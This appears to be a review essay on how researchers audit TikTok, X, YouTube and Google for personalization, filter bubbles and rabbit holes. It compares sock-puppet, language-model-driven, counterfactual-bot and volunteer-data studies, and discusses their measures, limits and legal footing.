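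Mosnar and colleagues conclude that findings from a single audit often hold only for a short time. The warning is sensible, but the re-run cannot show how much of the change came from TikTok's algorithm. The earlier puppets sometimes watched the videos they were meant to like for less time than the others, which could have made the effect of watching look weaker than it was. In 2025 the researchers requested their puppets' data from TikTok, as European privacy law allows, and found that most likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. If the recommender never received those signals, following would look weak for reasons unrelated to any change in the algorithm.

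The choice of measure also affected the results. When the team compared videos' hashtags using the Jaccard index, accounts in different countries appeared to get very different feeds. When they instead counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag or part of one, similarity was around 80% to 90% for accounts in the same country and about 65% for accounts in different countries, a much smaller gap than with the Jaccard index.

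Running the old and corrected methods side by side would have shown how much of the difference in results came from the method, but the old code no longer worked. Future auditors could at least separate changes in content from changes in ranking if each team saved every recommendation its sock puppet accounts received. Mosnar and colleagues published their code and data.

### Copying an account

Chandio and colleagues had to train a new puppet for every path because they could not copy one halfway down a tree. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to copy accounts on TikTok. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok's servers as an account watched or skipped videos, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos.

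To check this, they trained one account on cooking videos, cloned it four times and fetched the next 200 recommendations for each account without registering any views. All four clones got far more cooking videos than three untrained accounts did, and none differed significantly from the original. Here too, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the accounts were equivalent. If 30% of a feed is cooking videos, a 99% confidence interval from 200 videos extends about eight percentage points either way, so the check could miss a moderate difference.

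Cloning an account lets an auditor start from one history and vary only what happens next. In a small test, clones that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5% cooking videos, clones that skipped them got 16%, and clones that marked them "Not Interested" got 4.75%. In a larger experiment, some accounts that had skipped cooking videos began watching them again, and in all five runs they got significantly more cooking videos than matching accounts that kept skipping. Among accounts that had marked the videos "Not Interested", this happened in two of five runs.

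The method copies only what an account did in its main feed. In the larger experiment, the original accounts had also watched 25 videos found through search, so the clones were not exact copies. Comparisons between clones are still fair because all of them lacked the same videos. If the technique worked on YouTube, an auditor could place many identical puppets at one point in a recommendation tree and send each down a different branch.

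### Puppets run by language models

A scripted puppet follows a rule, such as watching any video with a certain hashtag, while a language model can read a post and choose a response that suits a given character. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to run 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, basing their demographics on the US census and their politics on the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. For each post, the model chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

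The audit's design separates the effect of a user's behavior from the effect of the age, gender and location that the platform sees. Older people usually behave differently online from younger ones, so it is hard to tell from a study of volunteers whether a platform is responding to a person's age or to their clicks. Each persona in this audit had 80 accounts with the same instructions. Twenty formed a baseline, and three other groups of 20 showed X a different age, gender or location.

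Averaged over all personas, these changes had no statistically significant effect on the kinds of posts that X's algorithm added to the feed, after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects passed the 5% threshold, about twice as many as expected by chance. Using a joint test, the researchers also found effects for all six kinds of content, such as political and toxic posts. They call this part of the study exploratory because each group was small, but it suggests that averaging over many users could hide opposite effects.

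Morosini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o does not have to behave like a person for such comparisons, because any bias that adds the same amount to every group's result cancels out. But the bias matters for estimating what a real conservative or progressive would see. The researchers set the model to pick its most likely answer, so the 80 accounts of each persona were close to 80 copies of one character. They also instructed the model to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts, probably more often than most people do. All the accounts were new, and X sometimes locked them until the researchers' software verified an email address.

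*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another kind of error that can arise when a model decides what a puppet watches. The study's 68 accounts used GPT-4.1 to classify each video from its description and an audio transcript. If a video matched the puppet's subject and stance, the puppet watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after a second or two. The researchers then used the same model's labels to measure how the feeds had changed. If GPT-4.1 misclassified a satirical video about vaccines as sincere, the puppet would watch, like and bookmark it, TikTok might recommend more like it, and the audit would count those as sincere too.

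On 350 hand-labelled videos, the model identified the subject correctly 95% to 98% of the time. It identified the stance correctly 90% to 100% of the time, but each subject had only 50 videos, so 90% means five mistakes. The researchers found these videos through search and acknowledge that this may have left out harder cases. Kaplan and colleagues used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in their test. A puppet that was supposed to like cooking would have skipped those videos, giving TikTok the opposite signal.

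Errors of this size matter less for the largest result in the Pecher audit. Among the puppets trained on only one contested subject, those interested in US politics were shown 5,117 videos on their subject and those interested in climate change were shown six. Both groups also watched any cooking videos that appeared, and these came to dominate the climate group's feed. For small counts, people or a different model should label the results, so that the same mistake does not affect both the puppet's choices and the measurement. Using language models also makes an audit harder to repeat, because companies withdraw old versions.

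### Countries and languages without audits

An audit in one country may reveal little about another, because the same ranking system selects from different material there. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms, of which 67 covered Google Search, 31 YouTube and 14 Twitter. One hundred covered the United States and 24 covered Germany, the next most studied country. Four included India, all of them comparisons of several countries.

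Coverage of languages was even more uneven. English was a focus of 132 audits, German of 15, and Mandarin Chinese, which has about 1.1 billion speakers, of five. None covered Hindi, which has 609 million. Urman and colleagues used English search terms to find studies, which could have missed some work, but checks in six other languages turned up no further audits of this kind. The literature is therefore mostly evidence about what platforms show English speakers, especially in the United States.

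Auditing a neglected country takes more than translating the search terms. For their study of Kyrgyz and Russian videos, Escher and colleagues ran their puppets on computers inside Kyrgyzstan, connected them to public networks there and set their browsers to Kyrgyz. They used each puppet only once to stop one test from affecting the next. Working locally avoids the proxy server faults that Mosnar and colleagues suspected, but it requires people and equipment in the country.

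### Access to data and the law

YouTube audits have also become harder to run. Researchers could once use YouTube's application programming interface (API), an official channel through which software can request data, to get a list of videos related to any given video without opening a browser. Google announced in June 2023 that it would remove this function and did so on 7 August. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, attribute the large number of YouTube audits mainly to the data that the API used to offer.

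API data was an imperfect record of what viewers saw. Ulloa and colleagues note that search engines sometimes return different results through an API than on their web pages. But without YouTube's related-video function, researchers who want to follow a chain of recommendations must run automated browsers, which are slower and can break the platform's terms of service.

Researchers justify this with different legal arguments. In the United States, Morosini and colleagues cite a ruling in a case that Sandvig helped bring, and they had a law clinic check their methods. That case was about criminal law, so the ruling does not stop a company from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract.

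Mosnar and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues, who audited TikTok, both cite Article 40(12) of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act as permission to break TikTok's terms for research on "systemic risks", the Act's term for broad harms such as threats to elections or public health. This is a generous reading. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data already public on their sites, for research on systemic risks in the EU. It does not mention automated accounts, and a feed that TikTok builds for one puppet is not obviously public. Pecher and colleagues also used servers in the United States, which makes the link to risks in Europe less direct.

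Another paragraph of the same article lets a national regulator require a platform to give approved researchers nonpublic data. That could include records of what the platform showed real users, which puppets cannot provide.

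## Separating YouTube's recommender from the viewer's choices

Even a complete record of what YouTube showed a viewer would not show whether the recommender had narrowed that person's viewing. That depends on what the person would have watched without the recommender, which nobody can observe. Suppose seven of the ten videos Ana watched last night lean right. The recommender made Ana's viewing less one-sided if Ana would have watched nine right-leaning videos using only searches and subscriptions, but more one-sided if Ana would have watched four.

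Sock puppets that accept every suggestion, like those of Haroon and colleagues, provide no viewer choices to compare with the recommender's. Panel studies record what volunteers watch, but not what they would have watched by following recommendations alone. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in an experiment.

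### Four copies of one viewer

The team used the market research company Nielsen's records of desktop browsing by 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They drew 24,871 histories, each 120 consecutive videos long, from the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. About two-thirds of the histories were almost entirely centrist, and about 1% were mostly far right. A random sample would have contained hardly any heavy far-right viewers, so the team chose 93 far-right histories and 32 centrist ones. They call these 125 histories "focal users", but the far-right ones came from a pool of only 90 people, so some people must appear more than once.

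For each focal user, four bots logged in to Google accounts and watched the first 60 videos of the history in order. At that point the recommender had the same information about all four. The control bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three, the counterfactual bots, stopped imitating the person and followed a rule for 60 videos:

- **Up next:** always play the first video in the sidebar, the list beside the video now playing.
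- **Random sidebar:** pick at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- **Random homepage:** pick at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The bots watched each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes, and halved the pauses between videos, so several months of viewing took two or three days. Because even identical accounts get different recommendations, the team repeated the procedure an average of 2.61 times per focal user, which produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each.

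The bots stayed logged in because the team's tests showed that recommendations matched the viewing history differently when a browser was signed out, though Chandio and colleagues had found little difference between logged-in and signed-out browsers. The team reused more than 150 accounts, clearing the watch history between runs, and saw no trace of the earlier topics in the first recommendations afterwards.

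### How far apart the copies ended up

The comparison is a subtraction:

preference = experience − algorithm

In their 2023 preprint, Hosseinmardi and colleagues use "experience" for the slant of what the control bot watched, which matched the person's own viewing, and "algorithm" for the slant of what a rule-following bot watched. Experience minus algorithm is positive when the person's own viewing was further right than the path the recommender offered.

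Each video takes the slant score of its channel. Channel scores average 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.08. The team counted scores within 0.08 of zero as centre, from 0.08 to 0.16 as right and anything higher as far right. "Far right" here means far to the right of the average channel, which need not mean extremist.

| Rule the bot followed | Estimated preference | Reported range | Size in standard deviations | Added by each far-right video in the first 60 |
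|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 | 0.002 |

All three estimates are positive, so bots that followed the recommender watched less partisan content than the real users did. The gap was largest on the homepage. It was small for centrist users and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. Twenty more far-right videos among a user's first 60 would widen the gap by about 0.06 for the up-next bot, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. In further experiments, the team found much the same pattern among heavy far-left viewers, and among the heaviest far-right viewers after the bots had subscribed to those viewers' three most-visited channels.

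Each headline estimate is the intercept of a regression that predicts the gap from a person's earlier viewing, so it applies to someone whose first 60 videos included none from the centre, right or far-right categories. It is not the average gap across users. The regressions explain only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap from video to video.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the gap did not change with the number of steps, and they take this as a sign that trajectories grow neither more nor less extreme. They report the change per step as 0.000, but a change of 0.0004 would round to the same figure and add up to 0.024 over 60 steps, nearly as much as the up-next estimate. The gap could also stay constant while the control bot and the rule-following bot drifted in the same direction.

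The team also tested whether YouTube overreacts when someone watches several highly partisan videos in close succession. Earlier work had shown that such viewers go on to watch more of these videos, but not whether the viewer or the recommender was responsible. The gap between the real viewers and the rule-following bots grew as the number of far-right videos in the last six of the learning phase rose from two to four. The real viewers kept watching partisan videos, while bots that had seen the same burst and then followed recommendations moved further away from them. The burst therefore looks more like a sign of the viewer's changing interests than a trigger for the recommender.

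### What the subtraction leaves in

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi says the gap reflects "an intrinsic preference of users" for partisan content. The experiment does not quite show that, because the real person's history already includes recommendations they accepted.

Suppose the sidebar beside Ben's video has 30 suggestions, three of them far right, and Ben always clicks on one of the three. A bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video one time in ten. The formula attributes the whole gap between Ben and the bot to Ben's preference, even though the recommender suggested every far-right video he watched. Ben might or might not have found those videos without it.

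The experiment is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's suggestions by themselves push partisan viewers toward more extreme videos. A heavy far-right viewer who let autoplay run would have ended up with milder videos. The experiment is weaker evidence about what YouTube would be like without recommendations, since no bot or person in the study used such a version.

The formula also takes preferences as given, though earlier recommendations may have helped form them. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less of what it calls borderline content, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period since then. Someone who acquired a taste for far-right channels from recommendations in 2017 would appear in their data as a person with a strong preference for them.

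Morosini and colleagues audited X with a method they call counterfactual auditing, which keeps behaviour fixed and varies the profile. The YouTube bots did the reverse, so they can test the effect of clicks but not of a user's profile.

### How long YouTube remembers

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured forgetting time, the number of videos a viewer has to watch after a change of taste before the recommendations match those of someone who never had the old taste. Bots replayed either 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 far-right histories, then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. This produced 233 trajectories containing 45,435 videos.

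In the sidebar, the average slant became indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's within about 30 videos, and far-right videos disappeared between the 30th and the 40th. The decline was equally fast whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos beforehand. The homepage started less partisan and also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos remained after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's decline, which was still under way when the experiment ended.

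These results fit YouTube's account of how it fills the two lists. They also mean that an auditor who looks only at the sidebar will underestimate how long a person's past viewing affects what YouTube shows them.

One person might watch thirty videos in a weekend and another in two months. The bots watched them much faster than people would, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues cannot rule out a different result at normal speed. The bots also followed the centrist history exactly, while a person trying to stop watching far-right videos would have to ignore the ones still on the homepage. Forgetting time therefore measures how quickly YouTube adapts to a viewer who has already changed what they watch.

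The direction of the change may also affect how quickly recommendations adapt. PsyPost's *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (2023) describes an audit in which bots with one political leaning watched 30 videos of another. Recommendations adapted at different speeds depending on the two leanings, which the researchers interpreted as a skew toward left-leaning content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested forgetting only from the far right to the centre, so their figure of 30 videos may not apply to a viewer moving from the far left.

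### Real viewers with and without a choice

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used people instead of bots to separate viewers' choices from YouTube's recommendations. In autumn 2020 they recruited 1,639 US YouTube users, who installed a browser plug-in and stayed logged in to their own accounts. Each person started from one of 24 seed videos, assigned at random and balanced between left and right and between political and non-political subjects. People in the "preference" condition then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while people in the "audit" condition followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the second recommendation.

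In the preference condition, YouTube showed Republicans somewhat more conservative videos than it showed everyone else, but the difference disappeared in the audit condition. Brown and colleagues conclude that viewers' behaviour is the main source of what they call mild ideological echo chambers.

The people in the audit condition also had years of real viewing behind them. If YouTube had relied heavily on that history for the list beside a video, Republicans' recommendations should have leaned right whatever they clicked. But the current video's leaning strongly predicted the recommendations that followed, and the influence of earlier videos faded quickly, with the latest two mattering most. This agrees with the short forgetting time that Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in the sidebar. Because everyone started from an assigned video, the study provides little evidence about the homepage,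 where the bot experiments found that past viewing has a longer effect.

Both the viewer's choices and the recommender's response to them produced the difference, though calling it user-driven is reasonable. If YouTube had ignored clicks, choosing conservative videos would not have changed what Republicans were shown next.

A simulation in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) helps to explain why the two conditions can give such different answers. Bots that accept every suggestion often reach fringe videos, but records of real viewers show that recommendations are not the main route there. The model has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to only a few users. The recommender offers 20 items at a time, based on what similar users have consumed.

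When the simulated users clicked at random, the share of far-left and far-right recommendations rose whatever item they started with. For a user who began with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps, although far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue. When users chose according to their tastes, they consumed less of the two extremes on average than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without recommendations. The model has no concept of extremism, so the same results would hold for any subject with a small, devoted audience, such as Japanese carpentry, the paper's example.

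Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters, and they use the model to show that the puzzle can be explained, not to give a realistic picture of YouTube. They fairly conclude that audits reveal little about how common rabbit holes are unless they model the viewer's choices. They criticised an earlier version of Brown and colleagues' study on these grounds. Brown and colleagues' 2026 article includes a group with free choice, so the criticism no longer applies in the same way.

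### One autumn, two headlines

The earlier version, *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2022), reported that the recommender "does, in fact, push real users into mild ideological echo chambers". According to the team's Brookings summary, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, the study used 25 starting videos and had 527 users each follow one of five click rules for 20 steps. Liberals and conservatives still ended up with slightly different recommendations. Because the rules determined what users clicked, the team attributed the difference to the algorithm.

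The 2026 article also uses data from autumn 2020 but finds no partisan difference among people who followed rules. Its larger sample may have corrected a chance result. The comparison also changed, from liberals against conservatives to Republicans against everyone else. The new comparison groups moderates and independents with Democrats, which could hide a small gap. The difference reported in 2022 was small enough that either explanation is plausible.

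The two versions also seem to disagree about rabbit holes, but the definition changed more than the evidence did. The 2022 version reported that few users fell into them, and the 2026 version reported strong evidence of them.

A 2022 study defined a rabbit hole as recommendations that had become both extreme and narrow. A user's recommendations had to be more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all those in the study and have a variance below 0.4 on a scale from −2 to +2. Of the 527 users whose paths the study examined, 14 (about 3%) met both criteria.

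The 2026 article uses "content rabbit hole" to mean that the slant of the video someone is watching, or has just watched, shapes the slant of what YouTube recommends next, whether or not the recommendations lead to anything extreme. It uses "radicalization pathway" for recommendations that become more extreme and narrower over time, and it finds no evidence of these on average. The earlier version's "rabbit hole" corresponds roughly to this radicalization pathway, and the two versions largely agree on whether it occurs.

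Both parts of the 2022 threshold are debatable. If the extremes are defined as the outer 5% on each side, any set of recommendations has them, even one in which every video is moderate. A variance of 0.4 also allows a fairly wide spread. A list with half its videos at +0.4 and half at +1.6 has a variance of 0.36 and would pass, although it stretches from close to the centre almost to the end of the scale.

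Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, set a stricter test, based on what people clicked. They recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020 and sorted channels into mainstream, "alternative", extremist and other. To count as a rabbit hole, an event had to meet four conditions, and each condition removed some of the cases:

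| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

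In the same data, the share of visits falls by a factor of about 17 from the loosest definition to the strictest. The final 3.0% of participants and the 3% in Brown and colleagues' working paper measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted people who clicked on at least one such recommendation over several months, while Brown and colleagues counted people whose whole list of suggestions had become lopsided after 20 assigned clicks.

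Other researchers define these terms differently. In *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026) describe rabbit holes in which viewers encounter biased content and misinformation, a definition based on the videos' quality rather than their similarity. In the experiments described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a "filter-bubble" recommender favours videos that match the politics of the one just watched. Brown and colleagues would now call that a content rabbit hole. Readers need to know which definition a headline uses to interpret its claim that YouTube does or does not create rabbit holes.

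Even a rare effect could matter at YouTube's scale. Megan Brown said in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022) that 3% of users were outliers, but that 3% of everyone on YouTube "is a really big number of people". But her sample was recruited through Facebook advertisements and leaned toward younger, better-educated Democrats, so the 3% can't simply be applied to all YouTube users.

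### Milder and narrower at the same time

Brown and colleagues found in both versions of their study that the longer people followed recommendations, the more these moved toward moderately conservative videos and a narrower range of slant, regardless of their politics. Brown placed the end point at about the level of *The Wall Street Journal*. In the 2022 data, this shift was much larger than the difference between liberals' and conservatives' recommendations.

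A recommender can make someone's viewing more moderate while also narrowing its range. Suppose Ana picks six videos with a slant of +0.8 and four with a slant of −0.8, for a mean of +0.16 and a variance of 0.61. A bot with Ana's history follows the recommender instead and gets ten videos at +0.1. The difference between the two means, +0.06, is what Hosseinmardi and colleagues call preference, and its positive value here means the recommender had a moderating effect. But the variance has fallen to zero, and the bot has seen no strongly slanted videos from either side.

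The counterfactual-bot study measures average slant, which does not distinguish a balanced mixture of videos from a uniform run of centrist ones. The moderation it found is therefore compatible with the narrower range that Brown and colleagues found. Pariser feared that people's recommendations would grow apart. If everyone drifts toward the same moderately conservative videos, their recommendations instead become more alike, but each person could still get less variety.

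The size of the narrowing is uncertain. The abstract of the 2022 paper describes an "increasingly narrow range", while Brookings calls the fall in variance minimal. The Brookings summary also pools many users' recommendations, so the variance includes differences between people as well as the spread within each person's list. The researchers chose starting videos from across the political spectrum, so the spread was wide at the outset. As the trails moved from those videos toward typical YouTube content, the pooled variance could fall even if no individual's list became narrower.

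It is also unclear why the drift is conservative. The recommender may favour conservative videos, or YouTube may simply have more of them. The NESS's *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post about the 2026 article, reports the team's further suggestion that conservative videos may attract more views, watch time or likes.

### What a single session misses

Participants in Brown and colleagues' experiment had real accounts with long histories, but they clicked through videos for only one session, so the experiment could not track how their clicks affected later homepages. Brown and colleagues caution that the recommender may still reinforce what users appear to want.

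In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated such a loop with Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm. At each step, a simulated user either took an item from the recommender's list or chose independently, and the researchers regularly retrained the recommender on these choices. They varied the adoption rate, or how often users followed the list.

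At the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations could appear to consume a more varied mix than those who relied on them less. But when the rate at which users adopted recommendations was held constant, each user's mix became less varied over time under every recommender tested. An auditor who compared heavy and light users of recommendations on a single day could therefore conclude that the system broadens people's tastes, even though everyone's range was shrinking.

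The result comes from shopping and music, and it may depend partly on how the simulated users behave. When they choose independently, 40% of the items they consider come from their own most frequent past choices, which could reduce variety even without a recommender. Consistent with that explanation, the adoption rate mainly changed the starting level of variety and had little effect on its later decline.

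The counterfactual bots ran for longer than one session, but the control bot watched the next video in the recorded history whatever YouTube showed, so recommendations could not affect its choices. The rule-following bots responded to what YouTube showed but had no viewer preferences to guide them. A bot run by a language model could respond to recommendations based on such preferences, and researchers could run it at normal speed for months, though its choices would still be a model's predictions of the viewer's.

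## Records of what real users searched for and watched

Researchers can record real users instead of simulating them. Volunteers let researchers save what Google or YouTube showed them during ordinary use, what they clicked, and where else they went on the web. Because volunteers choose their own queries and videos, these records include their wording and habits, which fixed-query audits and scripted puppets leave out.

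### What the records contain

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, used a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Whenever a participant searched Google, the extension saved the first page of results, and the researchers later extracted its links. They called a visit to one of those links a "follow". They also collected participants' general browsing, whether or not it began on Google.

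The extension that Chen and colleagues used for their rabbit hole test did something similar on YouTube from July to December 2020. It saved each video page a participant opened, including the recommendations (usually 20 videos) and the subscribe button, which reads "Subscribed" if the viewer already follows the channel. The team could therefore tell whether someone subscribed to a channel, but only if that person had opened one of its videos.

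A donated history is a copy of records that a platform or browser already holds. It can cover months before the study, when participants didn't know researchers would see their activity, but it captures only engagement. Robertson and colleagues took the 2018 clicks from Google's activity log. Google then changed the log, so for 2020 they built a tool that recorded which browser tab was active. The 2018 clicks span 253 days but the saved result pages span only 73, so the two don't cover the same searches. In 2020 both span about 206 days, so that year's data are better for comparing what people saw with what they chose.

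Both extensions ran only on desktop browsers. The Google extension also collected no data from private windows, where people may make the searches they least want others to see.

### Who agrees to take part

In 2018, 11.5% of the 3,106 people who took Robertson and colleagues' survey installed the extension and provided some data. In 2020, only 0.4% of 189,711 did. Strong Republicans made up 16.3% of the 2020 survey sample but 12.6% of those who installed the extension, while strong Democrats made up 20.7% of the sample and 27.5% of those who installed it.

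Chen and colleagues surveyed 4,000 people, of whom 1,181 installed the extension. They had recruited 1,000 people who had expressed strong resentment of women or racial minorities in an earlier survey, because they expected such people to watch more extremist videos. Only 97 of them, about 10%, installed the extension, compared with 39% of the nationally representative group. Some may have used a browser the extension didn't support. Even after the team weighted the sample to match the population, 51% of installers were Democrats, compared with 37% of everyone surveyed.

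Weighting can give the 97 people who installed the software more influence on the results, but it can't make them resemble the 903 who didn't. If the heaviest viewers of extremist channels are also the most suspicious of researchers, the study will underestimate how much people watch these channels. This should be less of a problem for comparisons within one person, such as between what Google showed them and what they clicked, because both records come from the same person.

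Donating a history takes more effort than installing an extension, since people usually have to request a file, download it and pass it on. *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) asked more than 900 German Facebook users to do this. About 80% were willing, but only about a third succeeded. People who trusted researchers more were more likely to agree. *Anything you would like to share*, which tested donations of browsing and YouTube histories from Google, also found that many survey participants dropped out and that the dropout was not random.

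### What Google showed and what people chose

News articles about Robertson and colleagues' study describe its counts differently. Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan "filter bubble"*, wrote of 102,114 "search results" for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020. These are counts of searches, each of which produced one page of results. According to the team's 2022 preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, the pages held about 1.2 million links in 2018 and 3.7 million in 2020, or 12 and 16 per page. Nature Asia's press release gives the total as over 328,000 pages, the sum of the two search counts.

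The number of people in 2020 is less certain. The preprint gives 459 people and an average of 492.5 searches each, which multiplies to about 226,000 searches. The figures that follow come from the preprint.

The researchers gave each news site a slant score from −1, for sites that only registered Democrats shared on Twitter, to +1, for sites that only registered Republicans shared. For each participant, they averaged the scores of the news sites in the search results, giving more weight to those near the top. They calculated separate averages for the news sites the person visited from Google and for all the news sites the person visited. For each of the three measures, the table gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat. It also gives the average participant's share of news links or visits that went to sites rated unreliable.

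| | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable share, 2018 | Unreliable share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| News followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| All news visited | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

In 2020, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the Google links they followed was more than two and a half times the gap in the links they saw. Random clicking would have made the two gaps about equal, so Republicans and Democrats who got much the same results were picking different ones. The gap in what they saw was small, a little wider than the distance between *The Washington Post* (−0.234) and *The New York Times* (−0.260). The gap in all the news they visited in 2020 matched the distance between Fox News and the further-right Breitbart.

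The link between party and exposure was also inconsistent. Once the researchers accounted for age, other demographics and the words people searched for, the differences in exposure between strong Republicans and independents in 2020 were no longer significant. The difference in follows between strong Republicans and independents remained in both years, but strong Democrats did not follow significantly more left-leaning sites than independents did.

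The results on unreliable news are weaker. In 2020 participants followed only 195 links from Google to unreliable sites, and about 7% of participants accounted for 90% of those visits. The share of unreliable sites in all news visited also depends on the recording tool, at 1.86% in the browser's own history but 0.99% in the team's log of active tabs, which is not far above the 0.72% in the search results.

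Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices contribute more than Google's algorithm to their contact with partisan news. The clicks on search results support this, but the browsing data support it less directly, because "all news visited" includes pages people reached from Facebook, Twitter or a news app's home page, where other algorithms had chosen what to show. The comparison shows that Google is not responsible for most of this contact, but it does not show that users' choices account for all the rest.

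### Opposing sides use different words

Participants in that study wrote their own queries, and the wording accounted for part of the small difference in what they saw. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of wording directly in *Searching for Affirmation*. They found that people with opposing attitudes to abortion used different vocabulary in their queries and got different results.

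*Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search*, a 2024 preprint, describes an experiment with 227 students at a university on the East Coast. In June 2022, the month the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, the students filled in a survey about their views. The researchers then asked them to imagine seeing eight social media posts and to write a Google query about each. The students ran four of the queries on their own computers and copied the result pages for the researchers. One query was about whether to wash chicken. The others were about a doctor fired for performing an abortion, a Catholic bishop who stepped down over his position on abortion, and a false claim that Planned Parenthood, a provider of reproductive health care, illegally sold fetuses.

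The team shuffled the students into random groups 10,000 times to test whether the two sides' results differed by more than chance. The sites, titles and text snippets differed by at least 16% more between the real groups than between random ones. The chicken query showed no such difference.

The queries on both sides were similar in meaning and style but differed in vocabulary. The preprint describes the vocabulary difference as significant but prints "p > 0.05" beside it, presumably by mistake. A statistical model found no significant direct effect of attitudes on results, only an indirect effect through the vocabulary of the queries.

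Habib and colleagues repeated the students' queries in new browser profiles with no search history. The wording still affected the results by a similar amount, but the model explained less of the variation, 0.3 compared with 0.5 in the students' own browsers. Elsewhere the preprint gives 0.3 for the students' own browsers too, so the size of the reduction is unclear. The published abstract reports only that the effect persists, "though reduced", without personalization. The repeat searches were also run later and from other machines, so some of the change could be due to time or location.

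History seems to have mattered more for which sources appeared. In their own browsers, students opposed to abortion got more results from right-wing sites, and more from low-credibility sites when they searched for the false claim. In the clean browsers, the tilt toward right-wing sites weakened and the tilt toward low-credibility sites disappeared.

The team suggests that Google learns from earlier users' clicks. People who use the same words tend to share opinions, so a new searcher gets the pages that like-minded people clicked before. The team did not test this. A simpler mechanism, text matching, would have the same effect, because a page that says "unborn child" throughout matches a query with those words better than a page that says "fetus".

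The experiment has limits. Nearly all the students were between 18 and 20, and two-thirds were men. They all responded to the same prompts, which probably made their wording more alike than it would be at home. The researchers judged the leaning of titles and snippets by how close their word embeddings were to those of "pro-life" and "pro-choice", which is a crude measure of opinion.

### How both findings can be true

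Robertson and colleagues averaged over everything their participants searched for, while Habib and colleagues looked at one divisive subject, and only at people on opposite sides of it. A large difference on a few subjects can produce only a small average difference. Suppose a strong Republican and a strong Democrat each run 100 searches that bring up news. Ninety-five are about storms, sport or celebrities, and return the same sources to both. The other five are about abortion, and there the average slant of the sources differs by 0.6, the distance between *The Wall Street Journal* and Fox News. Over all 100 searches the gap is 0.03, close to the 0.037 that Robertson and colleagues measured in 2020.

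Robertson and colleagues scored whole sites, so their scores miss differences between articles in the same newspaper. Habib and colleagues also compared titles and snippets, which would have revealed such differences.

Statistical controls can also hide the effect of wording. Robertson and colleagues held the content of queries constant to test whether Google treats a Republican and a Democrat differently when they search for the same things. That is the right test for personalization, but if partisans see different pages because they use different words, holding the words constant removes the difference that a critic of filter bubbles might care about.

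Audits that send the same query from every account exclude, by design, differences in how people word their searches. The low figures that Hannák, Krafft and their colleagues found are still good evidence about personalization, but they do not show that people with opposing politics see the same pages on the same subject.

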